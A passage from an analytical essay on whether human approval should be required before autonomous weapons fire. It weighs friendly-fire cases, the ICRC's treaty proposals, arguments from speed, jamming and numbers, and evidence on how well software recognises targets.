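The obvious objection is that a person made the judgement in 2009 and got it wrong. Others made the same kind of mistake in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and in another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues that critics of autonomous weapons rely on an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Few people can do that after 20 hours of fighting.

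The best reply is that Ramos was wrong because the intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all pointed the same way, and the platoon had no information that contradicted them. A machine that received the same reports would probably have fired too. But Ramos learned of the mistake within moments, from a panicked radio call, and immediately told the commander who had made the decision. An autonomous weapon with the same bad information might have kept firing at the same place.

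This reply shows that Ramos's error is no argument for handing the decision to a machine, but it doesn't show that people decide better. The software Ramos would have liked could have been designed to block a shot as well as to warn, so that neither Ramos nor the software could fire alone. Bo (2025), replying to Heller, rejects both the framing of a contest between humans and autonomous weapons and the promise that the weapons will aim with unprecedented accuracy. For a commander choosing a limit, the more useful comparison is between software alone and a person assisted by software.

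### The sky and the street

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work without a person's approval at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter and sensors can tell objects apart. But a street in a city at war is full of rubble, burnt-out vehicles, frightened civilians and fighters hiding among them. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

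Ramos's distinction suits the deep sea, where the CAPTOR mine waited for submarines. It suits the air less well, since Patriots shot down friendly jets in structured airspace and near-fratricide was common over the open water near Hormuz. The mix of friendly, civilian and hostile traffic seems to matter more than whether the fighting is in the sky or on the ground. Empty desert may be easier for an autonomous weapon than the air above a busy strait. A commander would therefore have to apply the distinction by area and hour, and require approval again when the traffic changed.

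### Context and intent

The law of armed conflict protects people according to what they are doing and why, and a sensor often cannot measure either. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same act whether the thief meant to sell the weapons or was taking them to the enemy, but the thief remains protected from attack only in the first case. In the second, the thief is directly participating in hostilities, and soldiers may attack for as long as that participation lasts.

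Surrender is just as hard to reduce to a target profile, because the law has no single agreed gesture for it. Some countries, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. On a sensor, a soldier bending to lay down a rifle can look much like one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. A soldier who surrenders or is wounded can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

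Approval of each attack has its clearest advantage here, because someone who approves a single shot has to judge only one person at one moment, not people who may not have arrived yet.

But the person approving a target may have no more information than the machine. In *What Comes After Geneva?*, Reed, a former military police soldier who has served in Ukraine, describes a discussion at a drone school near Kyiv about attacks on medical evacuations. Medics wear uniforms and may carry light weapons to protect themselves and their patients, so an operator watching a narrow video feed can struggle to tell a medic from an infantryman carrying a stretcher. Reed was more disturbed that some students treated this uncertainty as permission to attack.

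A person can sometimes judge a target better by seeking information beyond the feed. They can ask a neighbouring unit, order a warning, or wait to see where the stretcher goes. An approval step that leaves no time for this loses much of the advantage of human confirmation.

Ramos believes that the gap between calculation and judgement is permanent and that more data will not close it, which is a bold prediction to base a rule on. Scharre warned in CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) that the pace of change is a major problem for any ban based on what technology can do at the time. If the only objection to a machine is that it cannot recognise surrender, the objection no longer applies once it can. The arguments about refusal and responsibility depend less on how good the sensors are.

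### Refusing an order that makes no sense

A soldier who sees that the target coordinates are those of their own base will assume that somebody has made an error. Scharre points out that an autonomous system lacks this flexibility and will do what its programmers told it to.

The best-known case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a new warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He had orders to report an attack, but an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him, so he reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

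Petrov's role is sometimes overstated. *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, credits him with preventing an immediate nuclear strike. Scharre is more careful, since nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a report of an attack. The case does show a person using knowledge that nobody had put into the system, about how a nuclear war would probably begin.

Engineers can guard against errors they foresee. They can bar a weapon from firing at its own base, and the American C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically blocks fire into the airspace around friendly aircraft. A person's ability to refuse a target is most valuable against errors that nobody foresaw, because nobody can write rules for them in advance.

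People can also refuse an order that makes sense to whoever gave it. Roth, in *AI weapons systems are already here*, recalls that the Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak fell after the army made clear that it would not fire on protesters. Roth argues that robots would not have refused. A rule that one person must approve each shot would preserve only part of this protection, because a government with a thousand armed drones might need only a few dozen willing operators, while Mubarak needed thousands of soldiers to obey.

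People do not refuse reliably either. In 2022 Reed wanted to drop a grenade on a Russian observation post in a quiet part of the front, and the platoon commander said no because the Russians would take revenge and nobody needed to die. In *Keep the Human in the Loop*, Reed doubts that a machine would have reached that decision. But Reed also writes about allegations that members of another unit in Ukraine shot bound prisoners, which would have been a human decision too. Stories about refusal are memorable partly because they are unusual, and nobody has counted how many soldiers obeyed senseless orders for each one who refused.

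### Stopping after the first error

Even an approver with poor judgement may be able to stop a weapon that keeps making the same mistake. This is Scharre's argument for the human as a "fail-safe", and it concerns safety more than morality. Scharre distinguishes the fail-safe from the essential operator, who makes the weapon work, for instance by steering it, and from the moral agent, who decides whether an attack is worth the harm it may do.

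On 17 April 1999, two American F-15Es over Serbia had orders to destroy a mobile radar. One of them launched a guided weapon at coordinates supplied by headquarters, and a weapons officer steered it using the picture from a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing that anyone could identify as a radar.

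Scharre measures the risk of a weapon by the damage it could do between the time it starts to fail and the time somebody corrects it. Suppose a drone fires every ten seconds and its software mistakes every allied truck for an enemy gun truck. If the operator can only stop the drone, and takes 35 seconds to do so, it attacks four trucks. If the drone has to wait for approval before each attack, and the operator can see that the first wreck belongs to an ally, it attacks one. But if the operator sees only the software's label, the operator may keep approving attacks until the drone runs out of ammunition.

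The Patriot shootdowns support this argument less well than Scharre suggests. He credits human operators with quickly regaining control and keeping two accidents from becoming a mass fratricide, which a fully autonomous Patriot might have caused. No battery shot down a series of jets, but the crew that hit the F/A-18 may not have realised it at the time, and operators can act as a fail-safe only after they learn what the weapon hit.

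A cap of one attack would also have saved the other three trucks, without anyone approving the first shot. An approver, however, lets the drone carry on when the first shot was right. Scharre would combine automatic safeguards with human ones, as the C-RAM does. Its software keeps fire away from friendly aircraft, and an operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round before authorising the gun to fire. Scharre prefers this arrangement wherever feasible, but accepts that some attacks come too fast for it. At least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a supervised automatic mode when Scharre wrote in 2016.

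### Who answers for the decision

A machine cannot meaningfully tell a commander "It was my decision," as Ramos could, and nobody can court-martial it. Many critics think that this alone disqualifies machines from deciding to kill. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, insists that responsibility in war remains with humans. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, describes how responsibility spreads among designers, operators and policymakers until it is hard to find anyone who holds it.

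Having a person make the decision to fire has not guaranteed that anyone was held accountable for it. The Pentagon cleared the captain of the Vincennes and disciplined nobody for the Kabul drone strike. A person activates an autonomous weapon too, and a state could hold that person accountable for whatever followed. Bo disputes that mistakes in war must always leave a gap in accountability, whether or not artificial intelligence was involved.

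A person who approves a target is responsible for attacking that particular vehicle, while a commander who activates a drone is responsible for letting it attack vehicles of a certain kind. If the drone hits an ambulance, the commander can truthfully say that nobody chose to attack an ambulance. A law that made the commander liable anyway would give commanders a strong reason to set tight limits, but many would think it unfair to punish someone for an attack they could not have predicted.

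Requiring a person to approve every target can also be unfair to that person. Roth quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each target that software had proposed in Gaza and described the human contribution as "a stamp of approval". Israel's military maintains that analysts identify targets and authorised officers approve them, according to Outlook India (2026). If the officer's description is accurate, the approver can be blamed for decisions over which they had little control. The approver may also suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. *Conscientious Centaurs* examines how this may happen to people who work in teams with autonomous weapons.

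Chateigner proposes naming who is responsible at each stage and having outsiders test the software on problems its makers have not seen. After examining eight cases from 1988 to 2025, Chateigner concludes that no single safeguard is enough. On this view, a person's approval is worth having but cannot ensure accountability by itself.

### Three different policies

Some people who hold these views want a person to approve every shot. Others want to ban autonomous attacks on people, or to ban systems whose effects their users cannot predict.

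| Weapon | Approval of every shot | Ban on autonomous attacks on people | Ban on unpredictable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode, firing at missiles | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if the crew can predict what it will do |
| Sea mine that attacks only submarines | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone that attacks any soldier in a set area | Forbidden | Forbidden | Depends on how well its users can predict its effects |
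| Drone that attacks tanks and keeps learning after launch | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Drone that waits for an operator to approve each target | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The argument from responsibility supports requiring a person to approve every shot, as does the fail-safe argument when there is time for approval. The argument from context most strongly supports a ban on attacking people, because their status changes fastest. None of the three policies would restrict a weapon whose operator approves every shot, and whether approvers catch errors is a separate question.

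A monograph from the US Army War College (2026) instead urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and to define the human judgement it expects throughout the engagement process. A commander would then exercise judgement in deciding where, when and how to use the weapon, perhaps hours before it fired. That would satisfy someone worried mainly about careless planning, but not Ramos, because a commander planning in the morning cannot know what the child by the road will be doing in the afternoon.

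### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with both bans, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. In August 2026, its president and the UN Secretary-General renewed their call for a treaty. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* notes that they did not ask for a blanket ban. In their appeal, they called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line".

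One of the ICRC's reasons is ethical. In its 2021 position, since republished (ICRC, 2022), it objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors, software and machine processes. This objection would apply even if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

The legal argument for this view is that the law's obligations fall on people, so commanders must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine. Since they do not know what an autonomous weapon will hit, they must be satisfied before activating it that any attack it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it operates, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks they can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

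Supporters of this view doubt that any such limits would be enough for attacks on people. They add that a swarm that cannot recognise surrender or wounds could leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none. Landmines are a precedent. Most states agreed in 1997 to ban mines that a person sets off, though not anti-vehicle mines, after lesser restrictions had failed to protect civilians.

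The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover those whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what they will do. The ICRC expects this to include many systems that keep learning after activation, and some swarms. Laurent Gisel, who heads its work on arms and the conduct of hostilities, asked of a weapon that nobody can predict, "how is it possible to limit it?" (quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*). The line is hard to draw because the ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" without giving a figure, and because predictability depends on the user as well as the machine, as Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown suggests.

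Weapons outside both bans would face restrictions much like the limits commanders impose after an accident. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time, and where that is not feasible the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself. The drones that hunt gun trucks would have trouble meeting these conditions. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for converted utility trucks may attack similar trucks carrying families to safety.

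The ICRC supports its proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people partly by pointing out that armies have so far used them against objects. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier. A ban would now have to end an existing practice, which the ICRC itself considers harder than preventing one.

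A Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone to the station, and its software then appears to have picked out the propane tanks. Russia has not confirmed this. If the account is right, the drone was aiming at an object, so a ban on autonomous attacks on people might not have applied. The ICRC's restrictions would have covered it, because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature and civilians were all around them.

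## The view that approval before each shot is too slow

Approving each shot takes time and requires a working link between the weapon and the person who approves. Many soldiers and officials preparing for a war with Russia or China doubt they would have the time or the link. They think a commander who responds to a friendly-fire incident by making autonomous weapons wait for permission will make those weapons useless, much as the Air Force's 2003 order took the Patriots out of the fight.

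David Petraeus, the general who succeeded McChrystal in Afghanistan, and his co-author Flanagan make this argument in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs. They predict that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". They would instead have the commander exercise control before launch by specifying what the weapons may attack, where and for how long, when they must abort, and what they should do if they lose contact or meet something unplanned. After launch, the commander could redirect or recall them while the link lasted, and would remain accountable for what they did.

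Annett and Giordano similarly conclude in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that a request to approve or veto a specific strike comes far too late for a person to stay in control.

Armed forces already use weapons this way. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, described one case to Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot launches a radar-seeking missile at what they believe is an enemy radar, and nobody supervises the missile after that, even if the radar turns out to be on top of a school. Horowitz argues that people are responsible for any use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. The missile is most comparable to an autonomous weapon that searches a small area for a short time. The pilot had a particular radar in mind, while a commander who sends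 a drone to search for tanks all afternoon does not know which tanks it will find or what will be beside them.

### Fifty seconds

The argument from speed is easiest to check with numbers. In an invented example, a battery's radar detects a ballistic missile 100 kilometres away, approaching at 2 kilometres a second, so it will hit in 50 seconds. The crew wants to destroy it at least 10 kilometres away, which the missile reaches after 45 seconds. The interceptor averages 1 kilometre a second and needs 10 seconds to cover that distance, so it must launch within 35 seconds of detection. If the software and crew take 10 seconds to classify the track, 25 seconds remain for approval.

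An operator at the battery who needs 10 seconds can approve the shot with 15 seconds to spare. A headquarters that needs 30 seconds to take the call, look at the track and answer will be five seconds late. On these assumptions, there is time for semi-automatic mode but not for a higher-authority rule. If the radar first detects the missile at 60 kilometres, only five seconds remain, which is too little time even for the operator.

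Now suppose the threat is a propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second, so low that the radar detects it only when it is 20 kilometres away. The battery's crew wants to hit it at least 2 kilometres away, with a short-range missile that takes four seconds to cover that distance. Classification takes 30 seconds, because a slow drone is easier to confuse with a light aircraft or a friendly drone. That leaves almost five and a half minutes for approval.

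In a planned strike, a bomber is due to hit a building in 12 hours. The flight takes an hour and the staff need two hours to assemble the evidence, which leaves nine hours for approval.

| | Ballistic missile | Slow drone | Planned strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the latest acceptable hit | 45 seconds | 360 seconds | 12 hours |
| Flight of the interceptor or bomber | 10 seconds | 4 seconds | 1 hour |
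| Classification or preparing evidence | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 hours |
| Time left for approval | 25 seconds | 326 seconds | 9 hours |
| Simultaneous targets that one operator can approve, at 10 seconds each | 2 | 32 | Not relevant |
| Simultaneous targets that a headquarters can approve | None, at 30 seconds each | 10, at 30 seconds each | 9, at an hour each |

The argument from speed is therefore strong when the target is a ballistic missile, weak when it is a single slow drone, and has no force when it is a building.

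Even against ballistic missiles, a headquarters can sometimes decide earlier. A missile fired from several hundred kilometres away spends minutes in flight, and satellites can detect the launch before the battery's radar picks up the missile. In that time, the headquarters could authorise the battery to fire automatically at ballistic missiles for a short period. Ships' crews do something similar with the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Horowitz describes an operator switching on its algorithm when too many threats approach at once. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, says that Britain also uses the Phalanx and that such systems react faster than a human operator.

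In both cases a person decides when the weapon may fire by itself, but nobody approves the individual shots. This is much closer to what Petraeus and Flanagan want than to a rule that a higher authority must approve each engagement.

### When the link fails

A drone that needs approval before each shot needs a working radio link at the moment of attack, when the link is most likely to fail. A jammer transmits noise on the drone's frequencies, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. A drone that is 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer receives the jammer's signal 100 times more strongly than the operator's. Since armies put jammers near the things they want to protect, drones often lose contact just before they reach a target. Hills and the curvature of the Earth can also cut the link. CSIS calls dependence on this link the one critical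 weakness that today's unmanned systems share.

If every drone must wait for approval and hold fire when it cannot get it, an enemy can stop them all from firing by jamming their communications. A commander who lets them attack without contact removes that weakness but loses the chance to stop a mistaken attack.

In Ukraine, both armies have had to make this choice. According to Petraeus and Flanagan, Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing they will lose the link within minutes, and drones on both sides increasingly fall back on onboard software. Horowitz says that some Ukrainian weapons can fly the last kilometre to a target by themselves. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*.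 Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes AI-guided drones as increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

Some of these practices keep a person's approval. If an operator picks a tank on the screen and the software only steers towards it after the link fails, a person has confirmed the target. The Pentagon's 2012 directive allowed this. A drone that loses contact before anyone has picked a target, and then searches by itself, has no such approval. Accounts of "last-mile autonomy" often don't make clear which of these happened, so they are weaker evidence against approval rules than they first appear.

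Ukrainian forces have also found ways to keep a person in control despite jamming. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, although it can be cut and limits the drone's range. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only unmanned vehicles and drones, all controlled remotely by people. It lost none to jamming because it had planned carefully and used its radios with discipline. Petraeus and Flanagan themselves estimate that thousands of drones have AI-assisted targeting, compared with millions that people fly remotely. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that autonomy helps where links fail, but it does not show that an army loses if people still approve most of its shots.

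Jamming can also cause the mistakes that approval is supposed to catch. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory under discussion in the Latvian military was that jamming had confused the drones, which then locked on to the Latvian site by themselves. If so, someone with a working link who could still see the drones' position could have stopped the attack, but the same jamming might well have cut that link.

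A commander who relies on the decision to deploy can also do less after a mistake. The new limit applies to the next launch, but it cannot be sent to drones already in the air and out of contact. If those drones can fly for another 40 minutes when the commander learns that their settings were wrong, they may follow the old settings for all of that time. Anyone who wants to do without approval under jamming therefore has a strong reason to keep each mission short.

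### More targets than people

Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region during the 39 days of war that ended on 8 April 2026, according to Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). That is an average of about 170 a day, but attackers send missiles and drones in waves so that defenders cannot deal with them one at a time. If they had arrived one at a time, a single operator taking ten seconds over each could have dealt with a day's worth in under half an hour. In the timing example, an operator who approves shots in turn can deal with two ballistic missiles, so the third in a salvo gets through.

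Hawley is a critic of the Patriot's automatic mode, so his support for automatic operation against a mass ballistic missile attack carries weight. But it applies only to such an attack, not to a few drones or a lone aircraft that fails to answer an IFF query.

The argument from numbers is less convincing for weapons that search for targets. CSIS reports that a strike by one small Ukrainian or Russian drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to decide on the attack. At that rate, an army launching 50 drones together would need 150 to 300 people. But only the commander approves the target, so software that flew the drones and watched the feeds could replace most of the crew without removing that approval.

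Reviewing a large number of strikes would also take few people. According to POST, Ukraine's digital ministry has said that one of its systems supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. If each check took five minutes and the strikes were spread fairly evenly over the day, seven people on duty at all times could check them all.

Petraeus and Flanagan have in mind a more ambitious formation, as large as a platoon or battalion, whose machines share information and coordinate their attacks faster than anyone can follow. Requiring approval before each shot could hold up the whole formation, because each machine's next move would depend on what the others had just done. But they acknowledge that machines that operate autonomously from launch exist only in an early form, and that the US military has no joint doctrine for using such formations. Commanders setting limits on today's drones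 do not yet face this problem.

### The American doctrine and the British debate

The US Joint Staff's new edition of its targeting doctrine says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon approved the new edition in April 2026 but has not published it. The latest public edition is the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018).

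This sentence is a forecast in a chapter on the future of targeting. People who favour such systems can fairly cite it as a sign of where the Pentagon is heading, but it does not authorise anyone to use a weapon. In the same doctrine, the Joint Staff tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

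General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, expects the conditions that this argument depends on. In September he said American forces must assume they will be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time" (Harper 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). Someone could accept that forecast and still want a person to approve most attacks.

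British officials have discussed the question more openly. In May 2026 Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop but that Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". Some officials wanted to make human involvement in choosing targets optional. Carns said his own view was consistent with existing policy.

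He may have been right, because the policy is vague. Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. An operator who approves each shot would satisfy that wording, and so perhaps would a commander who approves a mission hours earlier. The campaign group Drone Wars UK calls the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", according to Computer Weekly. Britain went further in a 2024 submission to the United Nations and said that no state should develop or deploy weapons that operate without such involvement. The government would have to abandon that position to make involvement optional, but it could change its practice without changing the wording if it decided that approving a mission was enough.

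The ministry had already asked companies, in its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), to "assume automation; prove trust" and to design for operations at machine speed. Britain has since changed its prime minister and defence secretary, so Carns's remarks may not reflect the new government's view. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has signed an agreement to train British military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data and announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, support the investment but want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use the technology.

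### Writing the exception narrowly

A commander can require approval for some shots and not others. The American directive already exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, and a post-incident limit could include a similar exception. For example, the limit could require an operator to approve every shot, except that for ten minutes after headquarters declared a missile attack, the battery could fire automatically at anything descending towards the base faster than a kilometre a second.

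Fighter jets do not fly that fast, so the Tornado in 2003 would not have met the condition unless the radar had badly mismeasured its speed. It is harder to say whether the exception would have protected the F/A-18, because the crews were reacting to the track of a missile that did not exist. The exception would also leave out cruise missiles and many anti-radiation missiles, which fly slower than a kilometre a second, so the crew would still have to approve shots at them, perhaps within seconds. The commander could lower the speed threshold to include those missiles, but at some point fast jets would meet it too. A nervous headquarters could also declare a missile attack every night, which would make the exception routine.

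Petraeus and Flanagan themselves allow for some approval. In one of their examples, a commander lets autonomous weapons attack armoured vehicles moving in a set corridor, but requires a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. If jamming has cut the link, a drone that finds a tank beside a school cannot get confirmation and has to let the tank go. They evidently think losing the target is worth accepting near a school.

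This exception could cover most of a city. If schools stood a kilometre apart in a regular grid, the 500-metre circles around them would cover 79 per cent of the area. The exception would rarely matter in open country. Petraeus and Flanagan's position is therefore fairly close to Ramos's distinction between uncluttered places and crowded streets.

### Targets that can wait

Many military targets, such as bridges, bunkers and headquarters, will still be there the next day, and the attacker usually chooses when to strike. Speed therefore matters much less than it does against an incoming missile. A long target list can still create time pressure. Ten teams working around the clock would need just over four days to review 1,000 buildings at an hour each. Commanders can relieve that pressure by adding reviewers, shortening the list or starting the attack later, but these measures would not help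 a crew facing a missile 50 seconds away.

Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that, during the American campaign against Iran, staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Similar work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. One American strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. According to Cole and Wilkinson, the strike is alleged to have relied on outdated data, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. Haste may not have been the only cause, but the building was a fixed target, so delaying the strike to check whether it was a school would have had very little downside.

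Software can speed up checks as well as attacks. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could compare each proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check would make approval faster and better informed. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, therefore went too far when he told Computer Weekly that speeding up decisions about targets will "inevitably" mean more civilian casualties.

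Approval can be worth having even in a war where some autonomy is essential. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan because communications there may be impossible. But it also says that a Chinese blockade is more likely than an invasion, and that American leaders would probably use such weapons little in a blockade because they could escalate the conflict. A mistaken attack on a ship during a blockade could start a war that both sides were trying to avoid.

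### What the enemy's conduct changes

Carns wanted the option to remove people because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This could mean that an enemy without approval rules will act faster, which is the argument from speed and holds in the same cases. It could also mean that a country should not have to restrain itself if its enemy does not. But the enemy's rules do not reduce the harm from a country's own mistakes. If a British battery shoots down a British jet, Britain loses a pilot and an aircraft whatever rules Russia follows.

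The enemy's conduct matters when it changes the threat. A strict standard that saves friendly aircraft on a quiet day can let too many threats through in a mass attack, so a commander facing large swarms can have a good reason to loosen a limit on air defence. That reason depends on the size of the swarm, and it would be just as good if Russian officers had approved every drone in it. The swarm also gives the commander no reason to stop checking the trucks on the supply road.

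An unscrupulous enemy can even be a reason to require approval more often. Petraeus and Flanagan note that China's armed forces have published doctrine on attacking an opponent's AI by corrupting its data, disrupting its algorithms and using electronic warfare. If a weapon fires without approval, such an enemy could trick it into attacking the wrong target, for instance by making a friendly aircraft look like a missile on its sensors. An operator might be fooled too, but could also ask another unit what it sees.

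Petraeus and Flanagan also warn that if one side's autonomous weapons attack at machine speed and the other's autonomous defences respond in kind, both sides could be in a wider fight within minutes, without any commander having intended it. They want people to retain the decision on when to escalate. In a tense strait, though, an automatic battery that shoots down a single foreign aircraft may cause escalation before anyone at headquarters can make that decision.

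## Can a machine confirm a target?

Arkin would have software block any attack the rules forbid, and Petraeus and Flanagan would let weapons fire at whatever fits the commander's description. Both ideas fail if the weapon misidentifies its target, and Ramos expects that to happen in a crowded street. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "confirming a target" covers three tasks: recognising the type of object, telling whether it belongs to a friend or an enemy, and judging whether attacking it would be lawful at that moment. Current systems recognise types fairly well in familiar conditions. They mostly tell friends from enemies by location or radio reply rather than by appearance, and there is very little evidence that they can judge lawfulness.

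### Recognising the type of object

Radar can produce images of vehicles at night and through cloud. For years, software has correctly identified the vehicle in about 99 per cent of images in a standard public test of ten military vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, checked how much of that score came from the vehicles. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining thin frame of ground. The network still named the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground looked much the same in the training and test images, so the network could learn the ground instead of the vehicle.

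Shaya then used a newer set of images, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. A network trained in two simple scenes scored 96.8 per cent on new images from those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent in three new, cluttered scenes. Hiding the background raised the score in the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors. Telling 40 types of civilian vehicle apart is harder than telling a tank from a lorry, and a weapon with a short list of targets would probably do better. Even so, testing this network only in the scenes where it was trained would have greatly overstated its accuracy in the new ones.

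Tests with ordinary cameras show a similar gap. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested several general-purpose image models on clear photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. The best model scored 88.5 per cent, and a smaller one scored 81 per cent. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a TNO team gave the smaller model 289 images of vehicles cut from three videos of the war in Ukraine and asked it to identify only broad classes, such as truck or armoured personnel carrier. It scored 88 per cent on one video, 81 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. The researchers attributed the difference to video quality.

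In all these tests, the software received a picture with a vehicle already in it, whereas a weapon has to find the vehicle first. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports a European defence consortium's test of eight families of detection software on 3,316 frames of military footage that had never been public. The software had only to find people and vehicles. The study scored it by average precision, which combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The best reached about 30 per cent. On a stricter version of the score, none exceeded 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air, which is how most targets first appear to a drone.

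These scores make the software look somewhat worse than it was. Some detectors lost marks because the box they drew around a tank left out the barrel, which would hardly matter to a gunner. None of the detectors had been trained on military footage, and the researchers conclude that such training is still crucial. An army with years of its own drone video may have much better software, and would have good reasons not to publish the results.

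The evidence from combat is thinner. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones' recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, but these figures don't measure how often the software locks on to the right target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 and guided itself to what was probably a Russian tank. An operator had already picked that target, so the drone only had to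 keep following it.

### Telling friend from enemy

Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so correctly recognising a T-72 does not establish whose it is. Soldiers are even harder to identify. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. One of its developers told the BBC that AI may fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one because they may be wearing the same uniform. The company has left out automatic firing for fear of hitting its own side (BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*).

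An autonomous weapon can avoid having to confirm targets if it attacks everyone in a chosen area. Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian defence-industry figure, said of a test in which ten autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut, "Everything it sees will be killed" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026)). If no Ukrainians were in the area, the drones did not have to tell the two sides apart. Whoever chose the area had in effect identified everyone in it as an enemy before launch.

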